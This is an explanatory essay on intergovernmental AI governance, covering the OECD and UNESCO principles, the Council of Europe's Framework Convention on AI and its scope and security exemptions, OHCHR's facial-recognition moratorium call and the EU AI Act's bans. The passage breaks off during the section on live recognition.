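# How governments debate AI's effects on democracy, human rights and security, and the rules that follow

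## Background: the forums, the concerns and how an international text is made

Governments have been negotiating over artificial intelligence (AI) since the late 2010s, in settings that range from the United Nations and the European Union to disarmament talks in Geneva and summits of national leaders. They disagree about what AI does to democracy, human rights and security, and about which rules should follow. A few of the texts they have produced are law. Most are statements of principle. "AI" is a broad term in these debates. In the definition that governments settled on for the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), it means a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce a result, which may be a prediction, a piece of content, a recommendation or a decision. (The OECD is an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries.)

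### One system, four descriptions

Software that identifies faces in a crowd fits this definition, and governments can describe it in very different ways. According to OHCHR's *Impact of new technologies on the promotion and protection of human rights* (2020), a report by the UN's human rights office on technology and protest, the software turns the image of a face into a digital "template", compares it with the templates in a database, and estimates the probability that two of them belong to the same person. The operator decides how high that probability must be to count as a match. If the images come from street cameras and the comparison happens almost at once, the system is "live". A crowd scan checks everyone, whether or not they agree. The legal scholar Gabrielli (2025), in *The Use of Facial Recognition Technologies in the Context of Peaceful Protest*, contrasts this with unlocking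 a phone, where one person cooperates and the device checks one face against one stored template.

A data protection official will see a privacy problem, because the police must collect and process facial data from every passer-by to find one person. The remedy is rules that require the police to have a legal basis for collecting the data and to delete it quickly, and that give people the right to see and correct what the police keep. European institutions have made such rules for decades, so they are the natural place to take the complaint.

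An opposition politician will worry more that people will stay away from protests. Being in a crowd used to give people some protection against being singled out, and OHCHR warned that people who expect the police to identify them may not demonstrate at all. Gabrielli lists protests in India, Hong Kong, Chile, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom where the authorities used the technology. People who are most concerned about this danger tend to want the technology banned at demonstrations, and they seek a ban through human rights bodies and courts.

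Interior ministries describe the same cameras, with some justification, as a policing tool for finding suspects and watching borders at fairly low cost. The United Nations experts who interpret the right of peaceful assembly accept that surveillance technology can protect the public by detecting threats of violence, but add that it can also infringe privacy and other rights. If the only problem is that the tool sometimes goes wrong, better accuracy, trained officers and a judge's authorisation may be enough, and a national parliament can provide for all of these without help from abroad.

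Face recognition can also identify disaster victims who have lost their documents. A government without the engineers or computers to run such a system may think the main problem is that other countries have the technology and it does not. It would then want capacity-building, meaning help with skills, computing power, data and institutions, and would ask for it at the UN General Assembly, where developing countries are the majority.

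These remedies can conflict. OHCHR backed a moratorium on export licences for surveillance technology until exporters could restrict its use to lawful purposes or to countries where an independent judicial body must authorise it. A government that wants the technology would see the moratorium as another barrier put up by those who already have it.

A description of this kind is a frame, which is an account of a problem that gives a debate its starting point and suggests who is responsible and what remedy fits. All four accounts of the face-scanning system are accurate, so governments argue over which should come first rather than which is true.

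### Democracy, human rights and the senses of security

AI can harm democracy by producing false images of a candidate or flooding a public debate with comments from invented people. Judges and legislators may come to rely on systems whose reasoning nobody can check, and a few companies or officials may gain control of the data and computing that everyone else depends on. UN bodies discuss some of these concerns under the term information integrity, which means an information environment where accurate and diverse information is available and manipulation is limited. Democracy is a difficult basis for a worldwide rule because many of the governments negotiating it do not hold competitive elections. Protecting democracy also takes more than protecting individual rights, since voters can lose the ability to tell real recordings from fake ones without any one of them having a complaint to bring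 to court.

Human rights are more precisely defined, because treaties list them. AI affects privacy when it processes faces, freedom of expression when it filters what people post, equality when it works worse for some groups than for others, and the right to a fair trial when a court relies on a score the defendant cannot challenge. A rights-based approach means governing AI according to the duties states already have under these treaties.

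"Security" causes more confusion, because speakers use it for different things. Two delegations can both call for "secure AI" when one wants stronger intelligence services and the other wants protection from them. National security is the protection of a state and its institutions, and it is the usual argument for surveillance. International security is peace between states, and discussions of it cover weapons, escalation and the Security Council. People also use "security" to mean safety from AI systems themselves, both from ordinary malfunctions and from loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. Engineers use the word more narrowly. The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, distinguishes safety risks, which are unwanted harms, from security risks, which are vulnerabilities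 to attack.

Two further frames compete with these concerns. One, development or access, treats the unequal spread of AI as the main injustice. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), written by three legal scholars for EJIL: Talk!, describes a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, delivered a statement there that did not mention human rights, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law. The omission shows what the bloc's diplomats put first, though it does not prove that their governments reject human rights.

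Digital sovereignty is the claim that each state should control the technology, data and rules within its borders. Under a version of it in UNESCO's Recommendation, states may regulate data generated in or passing through their territory, so long as they respect international law. Governments make the claim for quite different purposes. They can use it to justify protecting citizens from a foreign company, or to deflect foreign criticism of how they watch their own citizens.

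### What human rights law asks of a state

The central treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966. The UN Human Rights Committee, the group of independent experts that monitors it, explained its basic duties in *General Comment No. 31* (2004). A state must not violate rights itself, and it must protect people from abuses by private parties, including companies. The Covenant does not bind companies directly, so a firm that sells a discriminatory system has not broken the treaty, but a state may have if it fails to take reasonable steps to prevent, investigate or redress the harm. Victims must have a remedy that works in practice. These duties cover everyone under a state's effective control, including foreigners, and they continue during armed conflict. A state cannot use its political, social, cultural or economic circumstances to excuse a failure, which makes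 it hard to argue in law that development must come before rights.

Most of the rights that AI affects are not absolute. A state may limit privacy, expression or assembly if it meets these conditions:

- The limit has a basis in law.
- It serves a legitimate aim, such as public safety or the rights of others.
- It is necessary, so that a milder measure would not do.
- It is proportionate, so that the harm is not out of scale with the gain.

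The state must show that a limit on a right is necessary, and no limit may destroy the essence of the right. National security is a legitimate aim for limiting assembly, but a government must still justify the limit under this test. In AI negotiations, governments often go further and seek a national security exemption, a clause that places national security activities wholly or partly outside a rule. Under a full exemption, a government does not have to justify those activities under the new rule.

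Suppose police want to use live face recognition at a march. Many forces would fail the first condition, since OHCHR found several countries using the technology at peaceful assemblies under weak rules or none. Police can legitimately aim to prevent violence, but not to compile a list of the government's critics. On necessity, OHCHR says the authorities should record a crowd only when there are concrete signs that serious crime is happening or about to happen.

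Proportionality is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose 100,000 people pass the cameras, 20 of them are on a list of suspects, and the system wrongly flags one in 500 of the others. It will flag about 200 innocent people. Even if it also flags all 20 suspects, ten of every eleven flags will be mistakes, and some of the people wrongly flagged may face questioning or arrest. The mistakes may also fall unevenly, because studies have found that these systems are less accurate for women and for people with dark skin.

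Better software would reduce these errors, but the objection would remain, because a flawless system would identify every demonstrator, and the prospect of being identified keeps people at home. OHCHR noted doubts about whether face recognition at a peaceful protest could ever pass the test. It discouraged the practice but set conditions for governments that continue it, including independent oversight and notice to the public. A government that scans every march would have a much weaker case than one with specific evidence of a planned attack, a short watchlist, a judge's authorisation and a rule that everyone else's data must be deleted.

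In *Glukhin v Russia* (July 2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's rights to private life and free expression by using face recognition to identify, locate and arrest him. According to Gabrielli, this was the first ruling on the technology by an international court.

### How governments make a text

A General Assembly resolution usually begins with one state, the sponsor, which writes a draft and negotiates the wording with other delegations. According to *Action Phase*, a United Nations guide to Assembly procedure, the sponsor then formally submits the draft, the secretariat translates it into the six official languages, and the Assembly adopts it by consensus or puts it to a vote.

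Consensus means adopting a text without a vote because no participant formally objects. States often join a consensus and then explain their reservations. Roughly 80% of General Assembly resolutions pass this way, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*. A single state can break the consensus by asking for a vote. If any state requests a recorded vote, the UN publishes each state's choice. Abstentions do not count as votes, so a text with 60 states in favour, 20 against and 113 abstaining would pass by a simple majority. Decisions on international peace and security need two thirds of the yes and no votes.

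Diplomats prefer consensus partly because an Assembly resolution is only a recommendation, and a government that voted against one is less likely to follow it. But seeking consensus lets each delegation demand changes in return for its agreement, and sponsors weaken their drafts to win over the last few. Where a vote is possible, a delegation that holds out too long risks losing the concessions it has won, because the majority may withdraw them and call a vote. In a forum that never votes, there is no such risk, and one determined state can prevent any result.

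Resolutions of this kind are soft law, which guides states without legally obliging them. A binding instrument creates legal duties for those who accept it or fall under it. The usual international form is a treaty, often called a "convention", which states join in stages. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* distinguishes adoption, which fixes the wording, from signature and ratification. Where a treaty requires ratification, a state that has only signed is not yet bound by its terms, though it must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose. China, for example, signed the 1966 Covenant in 1998 and has not ratified it. A state consents to be bound when it ratifies, and having this as a separate step gives its government time to obtain approval at home. The treaty enters into force once its own conditions are met, commonly a minimum number of ratifications. A state may also attach a reservation,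 which excludes or changes how particular provisions apply to it, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation contradicts the treaty's purpose.

An EU regulation works differently. It is legislation, and it applies directly in every member state without ratification.

Diplomats usually call a text a "declaration" when they want to state an aim without creating a duty, but the title does not determine whether the text is binding. The 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong is a treaty because Britain and China intended to bind themselves. Provisions of non-binding texts, known as soft law, can also become binding over time. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 began as a non-binding text, but parts of it reflected or later became customary law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as binding.

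The main forums differ in what they can do:

- The UN General Assembly, where each of 193 states has one vote, can recommend action and set up new bodies.
- The UN Security Council has 15 members, five of them with a veto, and is the only UN organ whose resolutions can bind the member states.
- The UN Human Rights Council, made up of 47 elected states, can commission reports and investigations and make recommendations.
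- The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the EU, drafts treaties, including one on AI, and is home to the European Court of Human Rights.
- The EU can pass laws that bind companies and public authorities in its 27 member states, as it did with the AI Act of 2024.
- The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons take place under a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons, whose members can add a binding protocol but work by consensus.
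- The OECD, the G7 and the G20 can agree principles among a limited group of mostly large or rich economies.
- The AI summits, which began in Britain in 2023, can produce declarations for willing governments to sign.

The UN bases its claim to legitimacy on including every country on formally equal terms. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) acknowledges that this wide membership also pushes the UN's texts towards the minimum that every country can accept.

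### The first shared texts

The OECD produced the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A group of more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and ministers adopted the resulting Recommendation on 22 May 2019. It contains five principles, commonly called the OECD AI Principles, and five recommendations for national policy.

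One of the OECD principles calls on those who build or operate AI to respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including equality, privacy and fairness. Another covers transparency, so that people harmed by a system's output can challenge it. The setting is still economic, and in the preamble the OECD governments link trust to the adoption of AI and hope to make trustworthiness a point of competition in the world market. They do not single out police, courts or armed forces.

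In May 2024, after chatbots and image generators had spread, ministers revised the text to address misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI. The revision called for measures to strengthen information integrity where technically feasible, and for mechanisms that let people override, repair or shut down a system that behaves in unwanted ways. OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents at that point, including the EU. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment that adherents are expected to do their best to meet, but it does not legally bind them. The text also has influence beyond its adherents, because the leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from it in June 2019.

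UNESCO aimed for a text that the whole world could adopt. Negotiators met in two rounds in April and June 2021, with about 300 participants from 102 member states and 49 observers, according to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021). The United States, which was not a member at the time, attended as an observer. The member states adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021.

They went further than the OECD on what governments themselves do with AI. AI systems should not be used for social scoring (rating people by their behaviour) or mass surveillance. As a rule, people should not hand life and death decisions to AI systems. Governments that buy AI for policing, welfare or the courts should put it under independent oversight, and judges who use it need safeguards for their independence. The text also repeats the test for limiting rights and, reflecting the concerns of poorer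 states, includes a passage on the duty of the most technologically advanced countries to share the benefits of AI with the least advanced. The document includes nearly every frame, which made it easier for governments with very different priorities to accept.

The UNESCO recommendation is not binding, and states apply it "on a voluntary basis". UNESCO gives them tools to assess their readiness and how a given system might affect people's rights. *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021), a report by the news agency Inter Press Service, points out that the organisation's 193 members include countries known to use AI for the surveillance that the text rejects.

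## The Council of Europe treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law

Almost every government accepted UNESCO's recommendation because it was voluntary. The Council of Europe spent much of the same period writing a treaty that would bind fewer states. The *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* (Council of Europe, 2024) opened for signature on 5 September 2024. It is the first international treaty on AI, but more than two years later it is still not in force.

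### How the states negotiated it

In May 2019 the Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers, called for a study of whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. An ad hoc committee, CAHAI, delivered the study in December 2020 and proposed a framework convention as one option. Such a treaty sets broad principles and leaves states wide discretion in applying them, whereas an ordinary convention imposes more concrete duties and gives rights to individuals. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) recounts CAHAI's reasons for the looser form: detailed duties might be premature, more states would agree to join, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

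A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) then negotiated the text in ten plenary meetings between April 2022 and March 2024. According to the explanatory report that the committee drew up alongside the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), eleven states took part besides the member states and the EU. Five were Latin American (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay), and the others were the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. Ministers had opened the talks to non-European states "sharing the values and aims" of the organisation, so treating AI as a problem of rights and democracy also helped determine who took part. China and India did not participate, and the Council of Europe had expelled Russia a few weeks before the first meeting.

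Much of the bargaining took place in a closed drafting group. The United States had asked for this to keep countries' positions from becoming public, according to a report by the news site Euractiv cited in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an article by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch. The committee never formally decided on the request, but the secretariat recorded a decision in the minutes. The committee's chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, defended confidentiality by arguing that delegates must be able to take positions without being quoted publicly. Stoyanova adds that the Council of Europe has kept governments' negotiating positions secret since at least the 1960s. As a result, most of what outsiders know about what each government wanted comes from leaks and the press, and they can see that a clause changed more easily than they can find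 out why.

The EU's 27 member states make up more than half of the Council of Europe, but in August 2022 the European Commission told them to stop engaging in the talks, and that November it received a mandate to negotiate for the EU. GPPi, a Berlin research institute, concluded in its study of the negotiations that the Commission and the United States dominated them. The Council of Europe's foreign ministers adopted the treaty in Strasbourg on 17 May 2024. Ten signatories, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, joined on the day it opened for signature in Vilnius.

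### What governments would have to do

Under Article 1, the treaty aims to ensure that everything people do with an AI system, from designing it to retiring it, is fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments must match their measures to how severe and how likely the harm is. The treaty takes its definition of AI from the OECD and does not address the economic side of the technology.

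The treaty was also not meant to create new human rights. Article 4 obliges each party to "adopt or maintain" measures that keep the use of AI consistent with the rights it must already protect. The word "maintain" means that a state need not pass new laws if its existing ones on discrimination, data protection and official decisions already deal with AI adequately, though it does have to check that they do.

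Article 5, on democracy, goes further than a list of rights could because it covers harms that give no individual a legal case to bring. For example, if ministers used AI to produce regulations faster than parliament could examine them, citizens could still vote and speak, but parliament would lose some of its control over ministers. Article 5 requires governments to act on such dangers without waiting for a victim. Its first paragraph protects institutions, including the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice. The second protects democratic processes, including people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely.

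One source of Article 5's second paragraph appears in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft* (2022), a leaked collection of responses to the treaty's first draft. In it, the organisation's committee on democracy and governance argued that democracy rests on two assumptions: citizens can form an opinion and act on it, and they can affect the decisions that others make on their behalf. The committee wanted explicit protection against bots, disinformation and the targeting of voters with tailored messages. The drafters later used the same two assumptions, in nearly the same words, to explain Article 5.

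However, the duty in Article 5 is soft. It requires parties to take measures that "seek to" protect democracy, and the drafters acknowledged that no agreed definition of democratic institutions exists. They also ruled out any change to existing standards on free expression, including those on political advertising, so a government cannot use the article to justify removing lawful speech. The treaty's remedies are for human rights violations, so someone who thinks AI is undermining the courts or parliament, but whose own rights have not been violated, has no right to complain under it.

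Articles 7 to 13 contain the general principles: human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. Most are brief and leave the method to each government. The transparency principle covers identifying AI-generated content, though the drafters conceded that even a system's designers often cannot trace how it reached a particular result. On equality, parties must forbid discrimination and also undertake to adopt measures aimed at overcoming existing inequalities. The article on innovation is the mildest, only calling on governments to allow supervised environments for testing new systems.

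Article 14, on remedies, is more specific. Where a system can significantly affect human rights, governments must ensure that information about the system and its use is documented and given to bodies entitled to receive it. Affected people must be able to learn enough to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed", and they must have an authority to complain to. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards. The drafters' main example is review by a person with the competence and authority to change the decision. Governments must also seek to ensure, where appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Each party decides what counts as a "significant" effect or a "substantially informed" decision.

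Earlier drafts were firmer. Stoyanova shows that the first two gave people affected by AI the right to see the relevant records, to have human review and to know that they were interacting with an AI system. The committee removed most of these individual rights in the July 2023 draft and the rest by the final text. In its 2022 comments, Japan had called the articles containing the rights to human review and to know about AI interaction "too ambitious" and doubted that they were feasible. It is impossible to say whether Japan's objection was decisive, because the later debates are secret.

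### Risk assessment, bans and supervision

Article 16 requires each party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessment must continue throughout a system's life and consider the context and, where appropriate, the views of the people whose rights are at stake. Parties must also require a record of the risks and of how those responsible dealt with them and, where appropriate, testing before first use and after any major change. A government may do some of this work itself by classifying types of system by risk in its legislation, or leave the assessment to those who build and run the systems.

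The 2022 draft had an appendix with a common method for these assessments. Türkiye understood it to be HUDERIA, an impact assessment for human rights, democracy and the rule of law that had come out of CAHAI's work. The final treaty has no such appendix. The CAI instead adopted HUDERIA separately, in November 2024, as guidance that no party has to use. It takes a project team through four stages:

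- The team describes the system and its setting, to find out where risks could arise and whether AI suits the task at all.
- It identifies the people whom the system may affect and consults them.
- It judges how grave each possible harm would be, how many people it would reach, whether anyone could reverse it and how likely it is.
- It plans how to prevent or reduce the harm, and how victims can obtain a remedy.

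The provisions on bans changed in a similar way. The first draft had an article on prohibited practices. According to comments by the Council of Europe's anti-racism commission, these included using social scoring to decide access to essential services where vulnerable people are at risk of harm. Malta agreed that such scoring needed regulation, but thought that an instrument about a technology was the wrong place for it. Sweden asked why the draft had singled out these particular systems. Article 16 of the final text contains no prohibition. It requires each party to assess whether a moratorium or ban is needed for uses that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so a party that considers no use incompatible does not have to ban any.

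Supervision of the treaty is mainly national. Every party must have at least one body that oversees compliance independently and impartially, with adequate powers, expertise and money, although the drafters accepted that this body could be part of a government department. The parties also meet as a Conference of the Parties, which can make recommendations but cannot make binding decisions. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the treaty to public authorities and to companies. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The treaty has no court, and individuals cannot bring an international complaint under it.

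Stoyanova concludes that successive drafts lowered the concrete level of protection, but she does not think abstract duties are necessarily weak. Parties have to read them together with human rights law, which courts can enforce. The European Court of Human Rights often draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, so the AI principles could eventually influence its binding judgments. That is plausible for the 46 states under the Court's jurisdiction, but it would do little for people in Canada, Japan or the United States.

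### The dispute over companies

The longest dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. They develop most AI, so a treaty that covered only the public sector would miss much of the harm. The first draft applied to the design and use of AI "regardless of whether" public or private actors carried it out, though it had some stricter rules for public bodies.

The United States proposed to limit the treaty to AI that governments use or that others use on their behalf, and to let each country choose whether to extend it to its companies. *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down*, a Euractiv report from June 2023, notes that treaties normally apply in full and a reluctant state has to opt out in public, so this unusual "opt-in" would spare it the embarrassment. *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*, a commentary on the political science blog The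 Loop, links the American position to President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. That order mainly gave instructions to federal agencies, though it also required companies developing the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government.

Talks stalled at the plenary of 23 to 26 January 2024. According to *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, by the American law firm Akin Gump, the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies. The EU instead offered an opt-out, under which the treaty would cover companies unless their government chose otherwise. EU members were not fully united. *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty*, an article from the civil society project CADE, lists Germany, France, Spain, Czechia, Estonia,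 Ireland and Hungary as willing to accept a narrower scope so that more countries would join.

Under the compromise in Article 3, each party must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, it must "address risks and impacts" in line with the treaty's purpose, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must state its choice in a formal declaration, which it may change at any time.

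Critics had attacked this approach before the text was final. ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), from civil society groups, warned that the treaty risked "giving companies a free pass" and demanded equal coverage of the public and private sectors. Müller, of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, counted more than 90 organisations behind the demand to regulate both companies and security agencies. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, had representatives in the EU delegation but still published a statement of its concerns on 11 March, the day the final plenary opened (EDPS, 2024). CADE's report links those concerns to the loss of the "transversal", or cross-sector, character that ministers had ordered for the treaty. That spring, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), which brings together members of national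 parliaments, gave its opinion on the finished draft. It called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole" and urged member states to close it by choosing full application when they ratify.

According to the treaty's explanatory report, every party must address risks from private actors but can choose how. It may use administrative or even voluntary measures, with no new legislation. For countries that do not apply the treaty's own rules to companies, the drafters expect policy "to develop over time". This describes the text fairly but only partly answers the critics, who objected to that freedom of choice. States that have ratified the 1966 Covenant on civil and political rights already have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies. For a party that chooses "other measures", the treaty mainly adds duties to declare its approach and report on it to the other parties.

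### National security and defence

The treaty's first draft exempted AI for national defence. Japan asked how this differed from "national security", a broader term, and questioned whether anyone could clearly separate military from civilian AI during development, since the same system can serve both purposes.

The final treaty deals with national defence and national security separately. Matters of national defence fall outside it. This wording comes from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work. The exclusion for national security is optional and conditional. A party "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to activities related to protecting its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities are consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect its democratic institutions. The treaty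 also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

ECNL's letter rejected "blanket exemptions" for security and defence. The Parliamentary Assembly proposed letting governments restrict the treaty on these grounds only where the activity complies with international human rights law. The explanatory report states that the security exemption is not a blanket one. A security measure that interferes with rights must still pass the tests in the human rights treaties that bind the state. The exemption depends on the purpose of the activity, not on which agency carries it out. The treaty covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. It also covers a system with both security and civilian uses when an agency uses it for civilian purposes.

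Formally, the treaty gives intelligence services no more freedom to violate rights than they had before, but it exempts them from its practical safeguards, such as risk assessments, documentation, information for the people affected and oversight of compliance. People under secret surveillance especially need these safeguards, because they cannot invoke their rights against a system they don't know about. The government also decides, at least initially, whether an activity is "related to" national security, and the Conference of the Parties has no power to overrule it.

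### One scoring system in three hands

To illustrate the differences, suppose the treaty is in force for a country whose welfare agency uses software to score every benefit claimant's likelihood of fraud. The agency suspends payments to those with the highest scores until an investigator has read their files.

The agency is a public authority, so the full treaty applies. The state must have rules requiring someone to assess the system's risks, record them and monitor the results. The assessment has to look for discrimination, since women, migrants or disabled people may receive higher scores for no good reason, and where appropriate it should include claimants' views. Losing rent money is serious enough that most governments would have to accept that the system significantly affects human rights. A claimant must then be able to find out enough about the score to challenge the suspension,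 and to complain to a competent authority. A human reviewer with the power to restore the payment would be a natural safeguard. The same rules would apply if the agency hired a contractor to run the software, because the contractor would be acting on the agency's behalf. But the treaty does not forbid the system, and if welfare appeals already provide all these things, the government need not add to them.

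Now a private bank buys the same software and freezes the accounts of customers with high scores. The treaty places a duty on the state, not the bank, and what the state must do depends on the declaration it has made. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the Dutch government's official record of the treaty, lists such declarations from three signatories. Norway has said that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, so a Norwegian customer should have protections much like the claimant's. Ukraine has opted for other appropriate measures. It would still have to address the risk of wrongly frozen accounts, but it could do so through banking supervision, consumer law or perhaps an industry code. The EU will apply the treaty to companies through its AI Act, whose list of high-risk uses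 includes credit scoring but leaves out systems for detecting financial fraud. A bank in the EU would therefore avoid the Act's strictest duties for this software, though not EU data protection law.

Finally, an intelligence service runs the software on bank records to find people who are financing a terrorist group. If the government relies on the security exemption, the treaty does not require it to assess the risks, inform the people scored or give them a way to complain. The service must still comply with the human rights treaties that its state has joined. In a Council of Europe member state, someone who discovers the scoring could go to the national courts and then to the European Court of Human Rights, relying on the right to private life. If the service passed its scores to the welfare agency to catch ordinary benefit fraud, the treaty would apply again because the purpose would no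 longer be national security. If the army ran the system for national defence, the treaty would not cover it at all.

### Many signatures, one ratification

The treaty enters into force after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them member states of the Council of Europe. The EU became the first to ratify it on 15 May 2026, at a meeting of ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Because the EU is not a member state, the treaty still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. The Dutch record, as it stood in October 2026, shows no date of entry into force and no ratification besides the EU's, so some websites are wrong to say that the treaty entered into force in 2025. Even if the four missing ratifications had arrived in December 2026, the waiting period in Article 30 would have delayed entry into force until 1 April 2027.

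The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) counted 21 signatories in September 2026: the EU, 15 Council of Europe member states and five other states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). A Council of Europe leaflet describes all G7 members as signatories, which is true only if the EU's signature counts for France, Germany and Italy. No EU country has signed separately, so the three ratifications needed from Council of Europe member states will probably have to come from non-EU countries such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or the United Kingdom. An anniversary conference in Zurich that September discussed Switzerland's route to ratification, among other subjects.

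The United States signed the treaty under President Biden on the day it opened for signature, and in September 2026 the Council of Europe still listed it only as a signatory. The signature does not oblige American agencies to assess their AI systems, offer remedies or report to anyone under the treaty. Until the United States ratifies, which normally requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate, it need only refrain from defeating the treaty's purpose, and it can end even that duty by making clear that it does not intend to join. It has not declared how it would deal with companies, and could wait until ratification to do so. The EU gave up automatic coverage of companies largely to keep the United States in the talks.

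## Facial recognition and surveillance: from a call for a moratorium to a ban with exceptions

The Council of Europe's negotiators took the prohibited practices out of their treaty and left each government to decide which uses of AI, if any, to ban. The European Union, which was writing its AI Act in the same years, kept its bans. The most disputed one covers live face recognition by the police in public places. In 2021 the UN's human rights office had asked governments to pause the use of this technology in public. The EU chose a permanent ban with exceptions.

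### The 2021 call for a moratorium

The UN Human Rights Council asked in 2019 for a report on how AI affects privacy, and Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner for Human Rights, delivered it in September 2021. The report, OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), covers policing, public services, employment and social media. It treats face recognition as one form of remote biometric recognition, which identifies people from a distance by features such as their face, voice or walk.

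OHCHR applied the usual test for limits on rights and stressed that some measures fail it no matter how carefully officials carry them out. Its example was a law requiring telephone companies to keep records of everyone's communications. Scanning every face in a street is a similar measure.

OHCHR's main argument was that remote recognition greatly increases the authorities' ability to identify and track people. Police have always been able to follow one suspect across a city, but following the whole population was impractical. OHCHR argued that people who cannot go about unobserved are less free to speak, meet, organise and travel. It was also concerned that even small error rates do a lot of harm when the technology is used on a large scale, and thought that governments should review their existing surveillance powers before adding new ones, because the effects accumulate.

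The office wanted governments to ban AI systems that can never comply with human rights law, such as state social scoring. For high-risk systems that might comply, it wanted a moratorium on sale and use until adequate safeguards were in place. It also wanted a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public places, at least until the authorities could show that they met data protection standards and that the system had no serious accuracy or discrimination problems.

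A moratorium of this kind puts the burden of proof on the police before they use the technology at all, while a ban with exceptions lets them start as soon as they have a qualifying case.

The UN Human Rights Council responded at the same session with resolution 48/4 on privacy. It welcomed the office's work in general but only noted its reports "with interest", wording diplomats use to acknowledge a document without endorsing its recommendations. According to the Geneva Internet Platform, a follow-up report in September 2022 covered spyware, encryption and the widespread monitoring of public spaces. The Council adopted further resolutions on privacy and on new digital technologies in 2023, and another on digital technologies in 2025. The Council can only make recommendations, so any binding rules had to come from legislators.

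### A market law that protects rights

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, five months before Bachelet's report, and OHCHR welcomed the proposal, among other efforts to limit live recognition. But the EU has no general power to legislate on human rights. The Act rests mainly on the EU's power to harmonise national rules so that goods and services circulate freely. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the law as a response to the risks of AI and as a way for Europe to lead globally.

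EU product law already worked in a similar way for toys, lifts and machinery. A manufacturer checks its product against legal requirements, usually with the help of technical standards, and keeps documents that an inspector can examine. The AI Act applies the same approach to a wider range of harms. For example, a company that sells recruitment software has to look for risks to applicants' fundamental rights as well as for malfunctions.

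The Act's duties depend on the level of risk:

- Article 5 lists banned practices. They include social scoring, building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras, and reading people's emotions at work or school.
- High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products and a list of sensitive uses in Annex III, among them recruitment, credit scoring, border control, policing and the courts. Their makers must manage risks, test their data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight.
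- Some other systems, such as chatbots and tools for making deepfakes, mainly carry duties to tell people that they are dealing with AI.
- Most remaining AI systems face few duties under the Act.

The Act's bans do not always match the dangers OHCHR described. OHCHR objected to police using emotion recognition to choose whom to stop or to judge whether someone was lying under interrogation, because the science behind it is weak. The Act bans employers and schools from using the technology but classifies police use as high-risk.

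Product testing also has limits. Engineers can measure how often a camera misidentifies people, but they can't test whether the police should scan a march, and the manufacturer may not know where its customers will use the software. Article 27 therefore requires public bodies, private providers of public services and certain banks and insurers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most high-risk systems. They must describe how, how often and for how long they will use the system, and who is likely to be affected and how. They must also state who will oversee it and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

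The user then notifies a national supervisory authority of the results. Article 27 does not require the user to consult the people affected, publish the full assessment or abandon the project if the results are bad, although OHCHR had recommended all three. The assessment could still lead officials to consider harms they would otherwise have missed, and it leaves a record that a regulator can use later.

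### The bargain over live recognition

The Commission's 2021 proposal banned police from using live biometric identification in public places, except to find victims of crime, prevent imminent threats or identify suspects in serious cases. The EU's data protection authorities wanted a general ban, and the European Parliament voted in June 2023 for a ban on live recognition in public with no exceptions for police. Several member states instead pushed for more room for law enforcement (Magenta, 2026, *EU warns Italy over facial recognition*).

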